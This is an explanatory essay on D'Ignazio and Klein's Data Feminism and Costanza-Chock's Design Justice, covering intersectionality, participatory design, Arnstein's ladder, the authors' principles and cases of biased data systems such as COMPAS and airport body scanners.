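# Data Feminism and Design Justice: Two Participatory Critiques of AI and the Obstacles to Applying Them in Large Organisations

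## Where do Data Feminism and Design Justice come from?

Data feminism and design justice are two related approaches to data, software and artificial intelligence (AI). Their advocates start from the observation that the people who bear the consequences of a data system usually have the least say in how it works. Both approaches draw on Black feminist thought in the United States and on decades of experiments in sharing design decisions with workers and residents. MIT Press published a book on each in 2020.

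In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) set out seven principles for working with data. Both write as data scientists, though Catherine D'Ignazio was a freelance programmer and artist before she became a professor, and Lauren Klein left software development to study early American literature. Costanza-Chock (2020), a media scholar then at MIT, had spent years on technology projects with community groups before writing *Design Justice*. Costanza-Chock credits the book's main ideas to the Design Justice Network, a loose association of designers and organisers.

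Costanza-Chock opens with an airport body scanner. The security officer presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female, and the software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and transgender, and neither norm fits. The machine flags the groin if the officer presses "female" and the chest if the officer presses "male", and either way a search by hand follows. The designers may not have meant any harm, but they assumed two kinds of body, so travellers who match neither face a search whenever they fly. The officer uses the scanner, while these travellers belong to its affected community, meaning the people who bear the consequences of a system whether or not they use it.

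A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. Developers fit the function to training data, a collection of examples, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples. The model tends to learn whatever patterns the examples contain. D'Ignazio and Klein cite Amazon's attempt to screen job applicants with a model trained on earlier applicants' résumés. Most of those applicants were men, and the model marked down résumés that contained the word "women". Amazon cancelled the project. The two books deal mostly with single-purpose systems like this one, rather than general-purpose models. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is a large model that a developer trains once and that others then adapt to many uses, such as the models behind chatbots.

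### Intersectionality and the General Motors case

All three authors build on intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so studying each alone does not reveal their joint effect. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named the idea. Her paper *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) draws on three employment lawsuits, of which the best known is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*.

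In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut its St. Louis assembly plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the newest employees first. Until May 1970, the company had kept women off the assembly line, except in a department that made seats and upholstery. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant's only Black woman employee before 1970 was a janitor. The plant hired 6 Black women in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, it employed 155 Black women in a workforce of about 8,500, under 2%, in a metropolitan area where they made up nearly 22% of the population. All of them except the janitor lost their jobs in the layoffs.

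Five of the women sued, arguing that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination. In 1976 the district court told them they could bring a claim for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The judge saw no earlier sex discrimination for the rule to prolong, because General Motors had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but those women were white. The judge recommended merging the race claim with another suit against the company. Crenshaw notes that the court in that suit never considered the seniority system. She concludes that the law protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men.

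General Motors hired Emma DeGraffenreid in June 1973 and laid her off seven months later, but D'Ignazio and Klein retell the case as though the factory had refused to hire her. This error obscures how the harm occurred. The women were fighting a rule that sorted everyone by date of hire and never mentioned race or sex. It harmed one group because the hire dates reflected an older pattern of exclusion, and a model trained on past records can cause harm in the same way.

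*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case Crenshaw discusses, also raised a statistical problem. The court would not let Moore, who had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, represent all the women at the firm. She therefore had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The court reasoned that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap, and it found no proof of discrimination in so small a number. The same problem arises when anyone splits a dataset by race and sex together, because the groups of most interest are often the smallest.

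The Eighth Circuit judges did "not subscribe entirely" to the district court's reasoning, though they upheld part of the result on other grounds. In 1980 another federal appeals court held that the law did protect Black women. Crenshaw acknowledges such rulings but argues that even sympathetic courts treated Black women's claims as departures from a standard case modelled on white women.

*DeGraffenreid* gives no rule for how finely to divide people into groups. The district judge feared that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the feminist philosopher Naomi Zack later made a related objection, that intersectionality divides women into ever smaller groups, each with its own feminism. Jennifer Nash, a more sympathetic critic, raises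 a different open question, whether everyone has an intersectional identity or only people with several disadvantages. These objections don't affect the narrow lesson of the case, which is that two separate tests can both find nothing wrong while a group that falls under both is losing its jobs.

### Interlocking oppressions and the matrix of domination

The idea that Crenshaw named intersectionality was already old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to nineteenth-century Black writers and activists such as Maria Stewart and Anna Julia Cooper. In the late 1970s the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston, wrote that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". For the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, intersectionality describes the position that a person or group occupies, while interlocking oppressions are the large structures that create such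 positions.

Collins's matrix of domination, from her book *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), describes how power works in four domains. D'Ignazio and Klein explain the domains with examples from the history of American voting: a constitutional amendment that reserved the vote for men, literacy tests that kept people from the polls, pamphlets that told women their place was at the sink, and a voter who finds at the polling place that her name has been removed from the roll. Examples from the two books show how data systems fit the same four domains.

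| Domain | What it covers | Example from a data system |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Laws and policies, and the institutions that carry them out | US immigration law favours some groups over others, and decision software helps officials apply those priorities |
| Disciplinary | The bureaucracy that administers and enforces the rules | Los Angeles sent police patrols where the PredPol software predicted crime, on the basis of records from decades of heavier policing in neighbourhoods of colour |
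| Hegemonic | Culture, media and ideas | In 2016 a Google search for "three Black teenagers" returned mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome stock photographs |
| Interpersonal | What individuals go through | A traveller who fits neither setting of a body scanner undergoes a search in front of the queue |

Costanza-Chock prefers another passage of Collins's book, which describes three levels (personal, community and institutional). The four-domain version has the advantage of separating a law from its day-to-day administration, where much government software is used. In both versions, Collins holds that everyone receives some mixture of penalty and privilege. Costanza-Chock's own example is that the scanner always raises an alarm, but white skin, US citizenship and a post at MIT make detention very unlikely.

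The matrix is a way of sorting and does not show which domain matters most in a given case. It is useful for checking narrow fixes. Face-analysis software, for instance, has performed worst on darker-skinned women, and the obvious fix is to train it on more varied faces. D'Ignazio and Klein describe how CloudWalk, a Chinese company that lacked images of African faces, arranged to get them from the government of Zimbabwe in return for a national face database and surveillance equipment. The deal may well make the software more accurate, but it also helps a government with a dismal human rights record watch the people in the photographs.

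### Standpoint theory and situated knowledge

The case for listening to affected communities rests partly on a view about knowledge. Donna Haraway introduced the term "situated knowledge" in a 1988 essay to describe how everyone, including scientists, knows the world from a particular body, place and history, so every account of it is partial. Standpoint theory includes the bolder claim that knowledge depends on social position and that marginalised positions can reveal what dominant ones miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Hartsock's 1983 version adapts Marx. In her account, the ruling class sees an economy as a system of exchange, while workers see it as production.

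The philosopher Sandra Harding used the theory to advise researchers to begin their questions from the lives of people at the margins, and to examine their own position as critically as their subject. By this reasoning, a transgender traveller at the airport would know something about the scanner that its engineers are badly placed to notice. But Collins writes, in a passage that Costanza-Chock quotes, "No one group has a clear angle of vision."

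### Participatory design and the ladder of participation

People affected by a design may know things that its designers do not. Participatory design involves them in making decisions, instead of only having them answer a researcher's questions. Costanza-Chock, following the philosopher Peter Asaro, traces it to the Norwegian Industrial Democracy Project of the 1960s and to trade unionists who worked with software developers such as Kristen Nygaard. The unionists worried that employers would use new technology to cut jobs and make the remaining ones less skilled, so they made the choice of technology a subject of collective bargaining. Meanwhile, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in Britain were studying how the design of technology could give individual workers more control.

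Several early experiments failed, in part because the available technology could not do what workers wanted. The standard example of success is UTOPIA, an early 1980s project in which the Nordic Graphic Workers Union, researchers and technologists developed page-layout software with newspaper typographers. When the method spread to the United States, it often lost its focus on democracy at work. At worst, Costanza-Chock writes, companies used it to collect product ideas. The Scandinavian workers also had a union that their employer had to bargain with, which people assessed by airport scanners or résumé filters rarely have.

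Participatory action research, a parallel tradition, treats the people under study as fellow researchers. Costanza-Chock names Kurt Lewin, Paulo Freire and Orlando Fals-Borda among its founders. In the 1940s Lewin, a social psychologist, proposed "action research", a repeated cycle of planning a change, making it and measuring what happened. Freire, a Brazilian educator, taught adults to read by discussing their own living conditions with them, because he believed oppressed people must analyse their situation for themselves. In the 1970s the Colombian sociologist Fals-Borda did research with peasant organisations and gave them the findings to use in their campaigns.

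All these traditions allow the word "participation" to be misused. Sherry Arnstein had often seen this happen as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban districts. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how far citizens determine the result.

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. In manipulation, officials seat residents on committees with no real function and point to them as proof of local support. In therapy, officials treat the residents as the problem. She tells of a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care classes.

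Three degrees of tokenism come above these: informing, consultation and placation. A meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, is an example of informing. Residents of a half-Black, half-white neighbourhood asked why four of six planned playgrounds were to go to the white district, and a city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Consultation means asking citizens for their opinions without any assurance that these will count, and placation means letting citizens advise while officials keep the right to decide.

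Only the top three rungs give citizens decision power, meaning the ability to change or stop a project rather than just be heard. In a partnership, they negotiate with officials. With delegated power, they hold most of the decision-making seats, and under citizen control, they manage the programme themselves.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was simplified. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. Arrangements that look the same can belong on different rungs, since a city might hire poor residents for their insight or to keep them quiet. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to participation, which she identified as racism and resistance to sharing power among officials, and a lack of resources and the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable group among residents.

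Costanza-Chock extends the ladder by plotting a project's position on it at each stage of design. The position can rise and fall, because a team may share decisions at one stage and only consult at the next. Costanza-Chock judges that very few projects stay at community control from beginning to end.

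## What does Data Feminism argue?

Arnstein judged a public programme by who made its decisions. D'Ignazio and Klein similarly ask who collects data, about whom, and for whose benefit. They argue that powerful institutions collect most data and gain most from doing so, but that other people can use data to challenge those institutions.

*Data Feminism* opens with the example of Christine Darden, a Black mathematician who joined NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia in 1967. Langley put men with mathematics degrees into engineering posts, where they could rise, but put women with the same degrees into a pool of human "computers" who did the engineers' calculations. Darden asked her division chief why, and two weeks later she joined a research group, but she was still promoted more slowly than men. Gloria Champine, of the equal opportunity office, had been compiling figures on gender and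 rank, which showed that men and women with the same credentials, publications and reviews rose at very different speeds. Champine drew a bar chart for the director of Darden's division, who was shocked, and Darden got her promotion.

D'Ignazio and Klein admire the chart but regret that Darden needed it. They think Champine probably drew it because Langley would not have taken Darden's word. The figures also compared women with men, so they did not show how much race had held Darden back, which matters for an intersectional argument.

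*Data Feminism* counts words, stories, colours and sounds as data if someone collects them systematically. According to a review in *American Scientist*, this definition is broad partly to resist gatekeeping over what "real" data are and who does "real" science. The book can therefore treat an art installation and a risk-scoring program as examples of the same activity, and its seven principles apply to both.

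### Examine power, challenge power

The first principle is to examine power. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that the people who build data systems come mostly from dominant groups and seldom experience the harms those systems cause, so they are badly placed to foresee them. The authors call this the "privilege hazard". It affects both what institutions count and how they count it. The artist Mimi Ọnụọha illustrated this in *The Library of Missing Datasets*, a filing cabinet of empty folders with labels such as "People excluded from public housing because of criminal records".

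*Data Feminism* uses childbirth to contrast what institutions record with what they ignore. Black women in the United States are over three times more likely than white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or birth. Yet when *USA Today* investigated in 2018, the country had no national system for tracking complications. The news organisation ProPublica tried to name the estimated 700 to 900 women who had died in 2016, and by 2019 it had identified 140. The retailer Target, however, had worked out which of its customers were pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion, to send them coupons. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that Target could profit from identifying pregnant customers, but nobody could profit from counting maternal deaths.

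The second principle is to challenge power, for example by collecting counterdata, which is data that communities or activists gather because official bodies do not. In Mexico, María Salguero has logged more than 5,000 killings of women and girls on a map since 2016, using press reports and messages from the public. She records the victims' names, ages and relationships to their killers. The unpaid work can take her three or four hours a day. Her map has helped people search for missing women, and she has testified before the Mexican Congress.

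In an older case, from 1971, young Black residents of Detroit and white academic geographers together published a map of where commuters had run over Black children. On one street corner, white drivers had killed six children in six months. Nobody had published such records, so Gwendolyn Warren, the local organiser who led the project, used political contacts to get details from the police. She also insisted that the geographers give something back, and they taught free college courses in the neighbourhood. D'Ignazio and Klein compare this map with one from 1939, on which Detroit's business leaders and a federal board used much the same techniques for the opposite purpose, marking Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for home loans.

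*Data Feminism* acknowledges that counterdata do not compel anyone to act. The killings in Ciudad Juárez continued to rise after a government commission produced fourteen volumes on them and an international court ruled against Mexico. Institutions can always reply that the data are too few or too messy. Repeating statistics about a group's suffering can also reduce the group to its problems, which *Data Feminism* calls a "deficit narrative". Kimberly Seals Allers, a maternal health campaigner, complains that figures on Black mothers' deaths lead white people to ask how they can save Black women. She is building an app where parents rate the care they received from hospitals and doctors.

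### Data ethics and data justice

Another way to challenge power is to audit a system that others have built. In 2016, ProPublica used the records of about 10,000 people in one Florida county to examine COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program more often mislabelled Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. None of the 137 questions in its questionnaire is about race, but the answers to some of them differ by race in the United States, such as whether the defendant has ever been suspended from school and whether friends or relatives have been arrested.

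An engineer might respond by adjusting the scores until the errors even out. D'Ignazio and Klein would examine the policing that produced the arrests and ask whether courts should use such scores at all. They express the difference as a set of paired terms. They consider the terms on the left, which are common in data ethics, useful but too narrow, because those terms place the fault in a flawed person or program.

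| Data ethics | Data justice | What the change of term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice | Attention to unequal power as well as good conduct |
| Bias | Oppression | The social arrangements that shaped the data |
| Fairness | Equity | Past disadvantage as well as present treatment |
| Accountability | Co-liberation | Joint work from which all groups expect to benefit |
| Transparency | Reflexivity | Disclosure of the team's own social position |
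| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture and context | Reasons why the records look as they do |

Data Feminism's move from fairness to equity has the largest practical consequences. It argues that equal treatment ignores past disadvantage, so people who are ahead stay ahead, whereas equity takes history into account and distributes resources to make up for it. It borrows an example from Costanza-Chock, in which a fair entering class at MIT today might consist of 90% women and people of colour because the university excluded women, among others, for decades. Applying this idea requires judgement about how far back to look, which exclusions to count and how much today's applicants should give up for them. Data Feminism concedes that equity is harder to model than equality, but does not consider it impossible.

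Co-liberation rests on the belief that oppressive systems harm everyone, including the people they favour. Members of dominant groups therefore work for their own freedom too, and should not treat the work as charity. The claim makes more sense as a moral one, because not everyone loses materially. By the book's own account, maps like Detroit's helped white families build wealth that Black families could not. The Detroit organiser Tawana Petty puts the claim in moral terms when she says that white people's humanity depends on ending racism.

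D'Ignazio and Klein turn co-liberation into conditions that an outsider could check. They contrast it with "data for good", the label under which companies and charities lend data scientists to worthy causes. In a co-liberation project, members of minoritised groups (groups that a dominant group devalues, whatever their size) lead the work, control the money and own the data. Technical experts act as guides and teach residents enough to keep the project running after the experts leave. In the Our Data Bodies project, for instance, researchers and organisers set out to study data profiling in three US cities, but changed the project's subject because the communities were more worried about surveillance. This is modest evidence that participants had decision power.

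### Elevate emotion and embodiment

The third principle is to value knowledge that comes through feeling and the body. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that even plain graphics persuade, although chart designers have long considered them neutral. Their example is a pair of *New York Times* charts of the US unemployment figures of September 2012. Both are accurate and look neutral, but one uses a downward arrow to stress the latest fall, as a Democrat might, while the other draws a line at 8% to stress how long the rate had stayed above it, as a Republican might.

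*Data Feminism* argues that if every graphic frames its subject, designers may as well use emotion openly. The design firm Periscopic, for example, drew each person killed by a gun in the United States in 2013 as an arc that changes colour at the age of death, then continues in pale grey to the age the person might have reached. The arcs multiply until they represent 11,419 people and 502,025 "stolen years". The visualisation expert Alberto Cairo worried that the public would not realise how far professionals had shaped the data to support a cause. The firm explained its statistical methods on the site, which partly addresses this concern, but few viewers are likely to read a methods page while they watch.

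*Data Feminism* also defends the needle that the *New York Times* put on its website on the night of the 2016 presidential election. The needle trembled across the range of likely results to make readers feel the forecast's uncertainty. Many readers hated it, but D'Ignazio and Klein suspect they were mostly upset by the result. They may be right, but a better defence would be evidence that the needle gave readers a more accurate idea of the odds.

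### Rethink binaries and hierarchies

Computers can only process data that someone has sorted into categories. The fourth principle is to question these categories, because people made them at a particular time and for particular purposes, and they often contain a hidden ranking of people. The gender binary is the main example. In 2014, Facebook began offering users over fifty genders, and a year later it let them type in their own. The researcher Rena Bivens found that the company still sorted everyone into male or female internally, which suited its advertisers. Maria Munir, a nonbinary British student, points out that an institution can refuse to record nonbinary people and then say there are too few of them to justify a change.

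However, D'Ignazio and Klein warn that more counting is not always the answer, because of a "paradox of exposure" in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted are also the most endangered by it. The United States census, for example, determines how the country shares out political representation and federal money, so a neighbourhood loses both when its residents don't fill in the form. But undocumented immigrants who fill it in may fear deportation. A proposal to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census made this dilemma worse, though the question was not on the final form.

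The paradox has no general solution, and the book describes designers who handled it differently. Public Health England, working with LGBTQ+ organisations, wrote a survey for people with HIV that asks separately about current gender and gender at birth, and lets people decline either question. A health agency needs this detail to see whom it is failing. By contrast, the makers of FollowBias, a program that guesses gender from names, used only two categories to avoid revealing anyone's gender identity against their wishes. In both cases the designers considered what the data were for and what could happen to the people in them.

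D'Ignazio and Klein set numerical targets for whose work their book would cite and discuss, then audited it against them. The idea came from a hackathon, a short event for inventing things together, that D'Ignazio had helped to run in 2014 to improve breast pumps. That event mostly served well-off mothers. For a second one in 2018, the organisers set targets for the diversity of participants and asked applicants to describe themselves. Isabel Carter, the book's research assistant, checked its citations and projects when the draft went online for public comment and again after the manuscript was submitted for copyediting.

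D'Ignazio and Klein published the targets and overall results in an appendix but kept the underlying data private. This protects the people Carter classified, some of whom might object to the label, but it also prevents readers from checking the totals. The audit is still unusual, because few authors who call for accountability publish figures that readers can use to judge them. D'Ignazio and Klein also say they are certain they made mistakes.

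### Embrace pluralism, consider context, make labour visible

The fifth principle is to embrace pluralism. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that the most complete knowledge comes from combining many perspectives, with priority given to "local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing". Their main example is the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a San Francisco collective of housing activists, researchers and artists. Its website links to 78 maps, many of them made with tenants' groups. One marks 5,000 evictions across the city with red bubbles and has blue ones that play interviews with residents. The interviews include details that a table of evictions would leave out. In one, Phyllis Bowie, who returned from the Air Force and built up a small business to qualify for a flat she could eventually own, describes how the city then removed her building's rent control.

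Another of the collective's maps shows why stories and local knowledge still need statistical care. It compares the locations of evictions with the stops of private buses that take technology workers to Silicon Valley. Between 2011 and 2013, 69% of "no-fault" evictions, in which the tenant had done nothing wrong, took place within four blocks of a stop. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of the city's rented homes are also within four blocks of a stop. If most are, the buses may have had little effect on evictions.

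The sixth principle is to consider context, since data are products of the circumstances in which people collected them. In April 2014 the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 young women from a school in Chibok, Nigeria. The news site FiveThirtyEight then used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to report that kidnappings in the country had soared, with 3,608 young women kidnapped in 2013 alone. The political scientist Erin Simpson pointed out that the site was largely counting articles, so one kidnapping that made headlines around the world appeared as hundreds. FiveThirtyEight retracted the story, though an outsider could hardly have known about the problem, because GDELT's documentation had described it as a record of events.

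The seventh principle is to make labour visible. Data work depends on many people, and those with the least prestige are usually left out of accounts of it. The women in Langley's computing pool worked out wing shapes and flight paths, yet most of the engineers never learned their names. D'Ignazio and Klein see the same hierarchy in data science today, with credentialed scientists at the top and the people who label data or moderate content at the bottom. They object on grounds of accuracy as well as recognition, because the people who prepare a dataset often know its faults best.

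### Does pooling perspectives produce more complete knowledge?

Pluralism makes the boldest claim about truth of the seven principles. It holds that many perspectives reveal more than one does and that marginalised perspectives deserve priority, two ideas that need to be tested separately.

The evidence for the first idea is good. D'Ignazio and Klein cite the cardiologist Nieca Goldberg, who found that heart disease develops differently in women, after decades in which researchers had mostly studied men. They also note that car makers long tested safety with dummies shaped like men, while women had a 47% higher risk of injury in a crash. But these cases concern who was in the data. An all-male team could and should have studied women's hearts. A researcher's own position seems to affect whether anyone thinks to ask. A Black teenager noticed what Google showed for "three Black teenagers",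 and Joy Buolamwini began her research on face analysis because a program could not detect her dark-skinned face.

A dispute over eviction records tests the idea more directly. Princeton University's Eviction Lab, led by the sociologist Matthew Desmond, wanted to build a national database and asked the San Francisco collective for its data. The activists asked how the lab would protect tenants' privacy and keep the records away from landlords. The lab bought data from a property broker instead. People associated with the collective say that they and another tenants' group found three times as many evictions in California as the lab did. The lab acknowledges that its Californian figures are too low, but Desmond argues that comparing cities requires records in the same form. Local knowledge gave the fuller count for California, but the standardised data let researchers compare places across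 the country, so which is more complete depends on what they want to study.

The case for giving priority to marginalised people goes back to standpoint theory. Critics of the theory ask whose standpoint should count, since members of a marginalised group don't all think alike. Data Feminism describes a dispute in the 1990s over whether the US census should let people tick more than one race. Multiracial families wanted the change so that the form would recognise who they were. The Congressional Black Caucus and some Black and Latinx civil rights groups feared that it would weaken their political voice. A rule that gives priority to marginalised people cannot settle a dispute like this one, because both sides are marginalised.

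Critics also ask why suffering a harm should make anyone an authority on its causes. Disadvantage can give people information, but it can also keep information from them. When two film professors counted women in the British film industry, they met a screenwriter who did not know that women in her profession were outnumbered four to one, because screenwriters rarely meet. Most of the families ProPublica interviewed about deaths in childbirth did not know that their loss was part of a pattern.

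Standpoint theorists reply that a standpoint has to be achieved, a point Hartsock and Harding both made in some form. A person has a social position from birth or circumstance, but a group reaches a standpoint only by examining its situation together, often during a political struggle. On this view, the screenwriter had a position but not yet a standpoint. The reply fits the book's best cases. Darden noticed a pattern and Champine's figures confirmed it, and Warren's neighbours knew that drivers were killing their children before they gathered the evidence that showed where.

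The reply also narrows the claim, because if people reach a standpoint through inquiry, their social position alone cannot show that they are right. Priority becomes advice about where to start and whom to ask, and the resulting claims still need evidence. D'Ignazio and Klein accept part of this when they write that pluralism does not give all truth claims equal weight. A separate argument for giving affected communities a say is that they live with the results. This argument would hold even if they knew no more than anyone else.

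Local Lotto, a mathematics course for teenagers in New York, supports this narrower version. The designers, who were white and Asian, wanted their mostly Black and Latinx pupils to study how the state lottery takes money from poor neighbourhoods. In one school, the number of pupils who could work out the possible combinations in a lottery draw rose from 2 of 47 to 21. But the pupils kept bringing up race, a real gap in the course's analysis, and some resented outsiders who seemed to be judging their neighbours for buying tickets. The designers later began to add race to the course and decided to bring in local people already working against inequality.

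### Objections from outside the United States, and the 2024 revision

D'Ignazio and Klein describe themselves as straight, white, middle-class women in the United States, and say their focus on race and gender reflects where they live. In 2022 the information scholar Zhasmina Tacheva criticised data feminism from the perspective of transnational feminism, which studies how borders and colonial history shape women's lives. She argued that a Western feminist lens limits the problems that critics of data science notice, and therefore the solutions they consider. She called for more attention to those most vulnerable to algorithmic harm, including people outside the West.

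The 2020 book includes work from outside the United States, such as Salguero's map and a Barcelona-based atlas of nearly 3,000 environmental conflicts. Such examples don't answer Tacheva's objection as easily, because it concerns the theory used to interpret them. A framework built on the history of race in the United States may be poorly suited to analysing caste or the aftermath of colonial rule.

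*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) gives a partial answer. It discusses the colonial dynamics of AI research and cites a later paper that Tacheva wrote with a colleague. It also points to groups such as Coding Rights in Brazil, IT for Change in India and Pollicy in Uganda, and credits Latin American feminists with linking gender to labour. Still, the analysis mostly starts from American companies and capitalism. Klein and D'Ignazio justify this by calling the United States the centre of corporate AI research, but it means that other countries appear largely as places where people feel or resist its effects.

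The biggest change in the 2024 paper is its greater attention to economic power. The book dealt mainly with the absence of women and minoritised groups from data science, both as researchers and as subjects. Klein and D'Ignazio now describe a near-total "capture" of AI research by corporations, which decide what questions researchers ask and whom the resulting models serve. In housing, for example, landlords can buy software that rates prospective tenants on eviction records, arrests and credit scores, while tenants have no comparable way to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. A more representative dataset would not correct this imbalance, so Klein and D'Ignazio want systems that serve tenants.

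D'Ignazio and Klein call this approach anti-capitalist, and it requires readers to accept more than the book did. Someone can agree that a dataset reflects past discrimination without agreeing that capitalism depends on racial and gender hierarchy. Profit also doesn't explain every harm. In one of the book's examples, a public agency in Pennsylvania used a model to predict child abuse because it wanted to make the best use of a small staff. Poor parents use public services more, so the agency held more records on them and the model flagged them more often.

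Klein and D'Ignazio also call current AI models "status quo machines", because developers train them on data from the past and the models favour likely outputs over unlikely ones. This is more a tendency than a limit, since developers can make a model choose less likely words more often. Klein and D'Ignazio themselves mention uses that challenge the status quo, such as Indigenous-led speech software that helps revive the Māori language and a project that tests which policies might best close the wealth gap between Black and white families.

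The paper proposes two possible additions to the seven principles, the first of which concerns the environment. AI uses a great deal of energy and water, and people in poorer countries suffer most from climate change despite contributing least to it. Klein and D'Ignazio report that Google's annual water use rose 20% in a year to 5.6 billion gallons, and that an average Meta data centre uses as much electricity as 150,000 homes. These figures cover the companies' services in general, so they indicate the scale of the industry but not how much of the energy and water is used for AI.

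The other possible principle is consent. Klein and D'Ignazio are concerned about the use of AI to make fake pornographic images of women, and about models trained on people's posts, artwork and family photographs without their knowledge. They start from the health organisation Planned Parenthood's definition, which says consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Training a large model on material from the web meets almost none of these conditions, and is especially hard to reverse once finished. Klein and D'Ignazio also note that feminists have criticised consent as too focused on the individual, and suggest that a principle for AI might need to be collective. For example, one relative may agree to the use of a family photograph while the others in it do not.

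## What does Design Justice argue?

In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock argues that the people who will live with a design should lead the work from the beginning and own the results. This goes further than asking for consent, even from a whole group, which only lets people accept or refuse what somebody else has planned. The argument covers everything people design, including toilets and door handles, but it starts with the airport scanner that flagged the author's body as a risk.

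### The scanner, step by step

In June 2017, Costanza-Chock went through security at Detroit's airport. The check relied on the assumption that every traveller is clearly male or female, which affected the interface, the data, the algorithm and the search.

The officer chose one of the two buttons based on the traveller's appearance. The manufacturer and its subcontractors had built the data behind each button, with clickworkers labelling and sorting the examples. The algorithm then treated any large difference from the chosen norm as a risk and marked the spot in yellow on an outline of a body, so a hidden weapon and an unexpected body shape could set off the same alarm.

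The rules for the search rested on the same assumption. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport checks, required travellers to be searched by an officer of the gender they appeared to be. Officers often could not tell whether a man or a woman should search Costanza-Chock. This time a male officer called out "I'll do it!", but the woman operating the scanner stopped him and asked what Costanza-Chock preferred. Costanza-Chock preferred neither, but the procedure did not allow that, so the scanner operator did the search while other passengers looked on.

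Fixing only one of these steps would not be enough. If the manufacturer removed the buttons, the software would still need some norm to compare bodies with. If the company gathered data on more kinds of bodies, officers would still have to sort travellers by gender before a search. *Design Justice* adds that airport checks also single out Black women for their hair, Sikh men and Muslim women for head coverings, and disabled people for prostheses. Someone who belongs to several of these groups runs the highest risk.

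The story explains how the harm happens, but only false-alarm rates for each group would show how common it is. A scanner that tolerated more unusual shapes might also miss more weapons. Costanza-Chock hints that the scanners add little security anyway, borrowing security expert Bruce Schneier's phrase "security theater", but does not argue the point.

### Ten principles from Detroit

Costanza-Chock was returning from the Allied Media Conference, a yearly gathering of activists, artists and technologists. The Design Justice Network began there in 2015, when thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers attended a workshop on what design justice should mean. The workshop's planners wanted to get beyond "design for good", because a designer's good intentions do not guarantee a good result.

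The Design Justice Network's *Design Justice Zine Issue 1* describes how participants looked at three Detroit stories about "design for change": a city plan called Detroit Future City, the watchmaker Shinola, and the EMPWR coat, which doubles as a sleeping bag for homeless people. For each story, they drew a Venn diagram of the people who took part in the design, the people it harmed and the people who benefited. These diagrams make it easy to spot people whom a project harms but doesn't involve.

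In *2016 Network Gathering*, the designer Una Lee (2016) describes a second meeting in Detroit, where thirty designers and organisers worked on a shared definition. The Design Justice Network's coordinators revised the draft principles, conference participants revised them again in 2017, and the Network released ten in 2018. It calls them "a living document". The principles can be grouped by the four questions they answer.

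| Question | What the principles ask for (with their numbers in the list) |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Designers put the voices of directly affected people at the centre (2), expect change to emerge from an accountable and collaborative process (4), act as facilitators rather than experts (5), and treat everyone as an expert on their own experience (6) |
| Who benefits? | Design sustains and empowers communities and helps to free them from oppression (1), its effect on them matters more than the designer's intentions (3), and it exploits nobody and reconnects people to the earth and each other (9) |
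| Who owns the result? | Designers share their knowledge and tools (7) and work towards lasting results that communities lead and control (8) |
| Should anyone build something new? | Designers first look for what already works locally, and respect traditional and Indigenous knowledge (10) |

These demands differ in strength. A company could claim to put affected people's voices at the centre by interviewing them, while keeping every decision to itself. The eighth principle goes further because control includes the power to decide, but designers need only "work towards" it. None of the ten principles covers how a community should reach a decision, or what a designer should do if the community makes a bad one.

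The tenth principle is unusual for a profession paid to produce new designs. *Design Justice* cites a user researcher who saw an iPad tool for elderly people fail completely. A brochure made afterwards was much more successful.

When the book came out, over 300 people and organisations had adopted the principles. *Design Justice Network*, a page from Allied Media Projects, the organisation behind the conference, later reported over 2,700 signatories. Interest has grown, but signing the principles is weak evidence of how people work.

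### Values: whom does a design suit?

The first main chapter of *Design Justice* begins with affordances, the actions an object makes possible and suggests to its user. A chair affords sitting, and a button affords pressing. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* helped make the idea standard in software design. Costanza-Chock complains that Norman says almost nothing about race, class, gender or disability, and treats users as if they were much the same.

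Affordances are unequal in two ways. Some people cannot perceive them, as when a picture of a floppy disk does not suggest "save" to someone who has never used a floppy disk. Other people perceive an affordance but cannot use it, as when a wheelchair user meets a flight of stairs. The philosopher D. E. Wittkower also describes "dysaffordances", which require people to misidentify themselves before they can use something. An airline booking form that offers only "male" and "female" requires this of nonbinary passengers.

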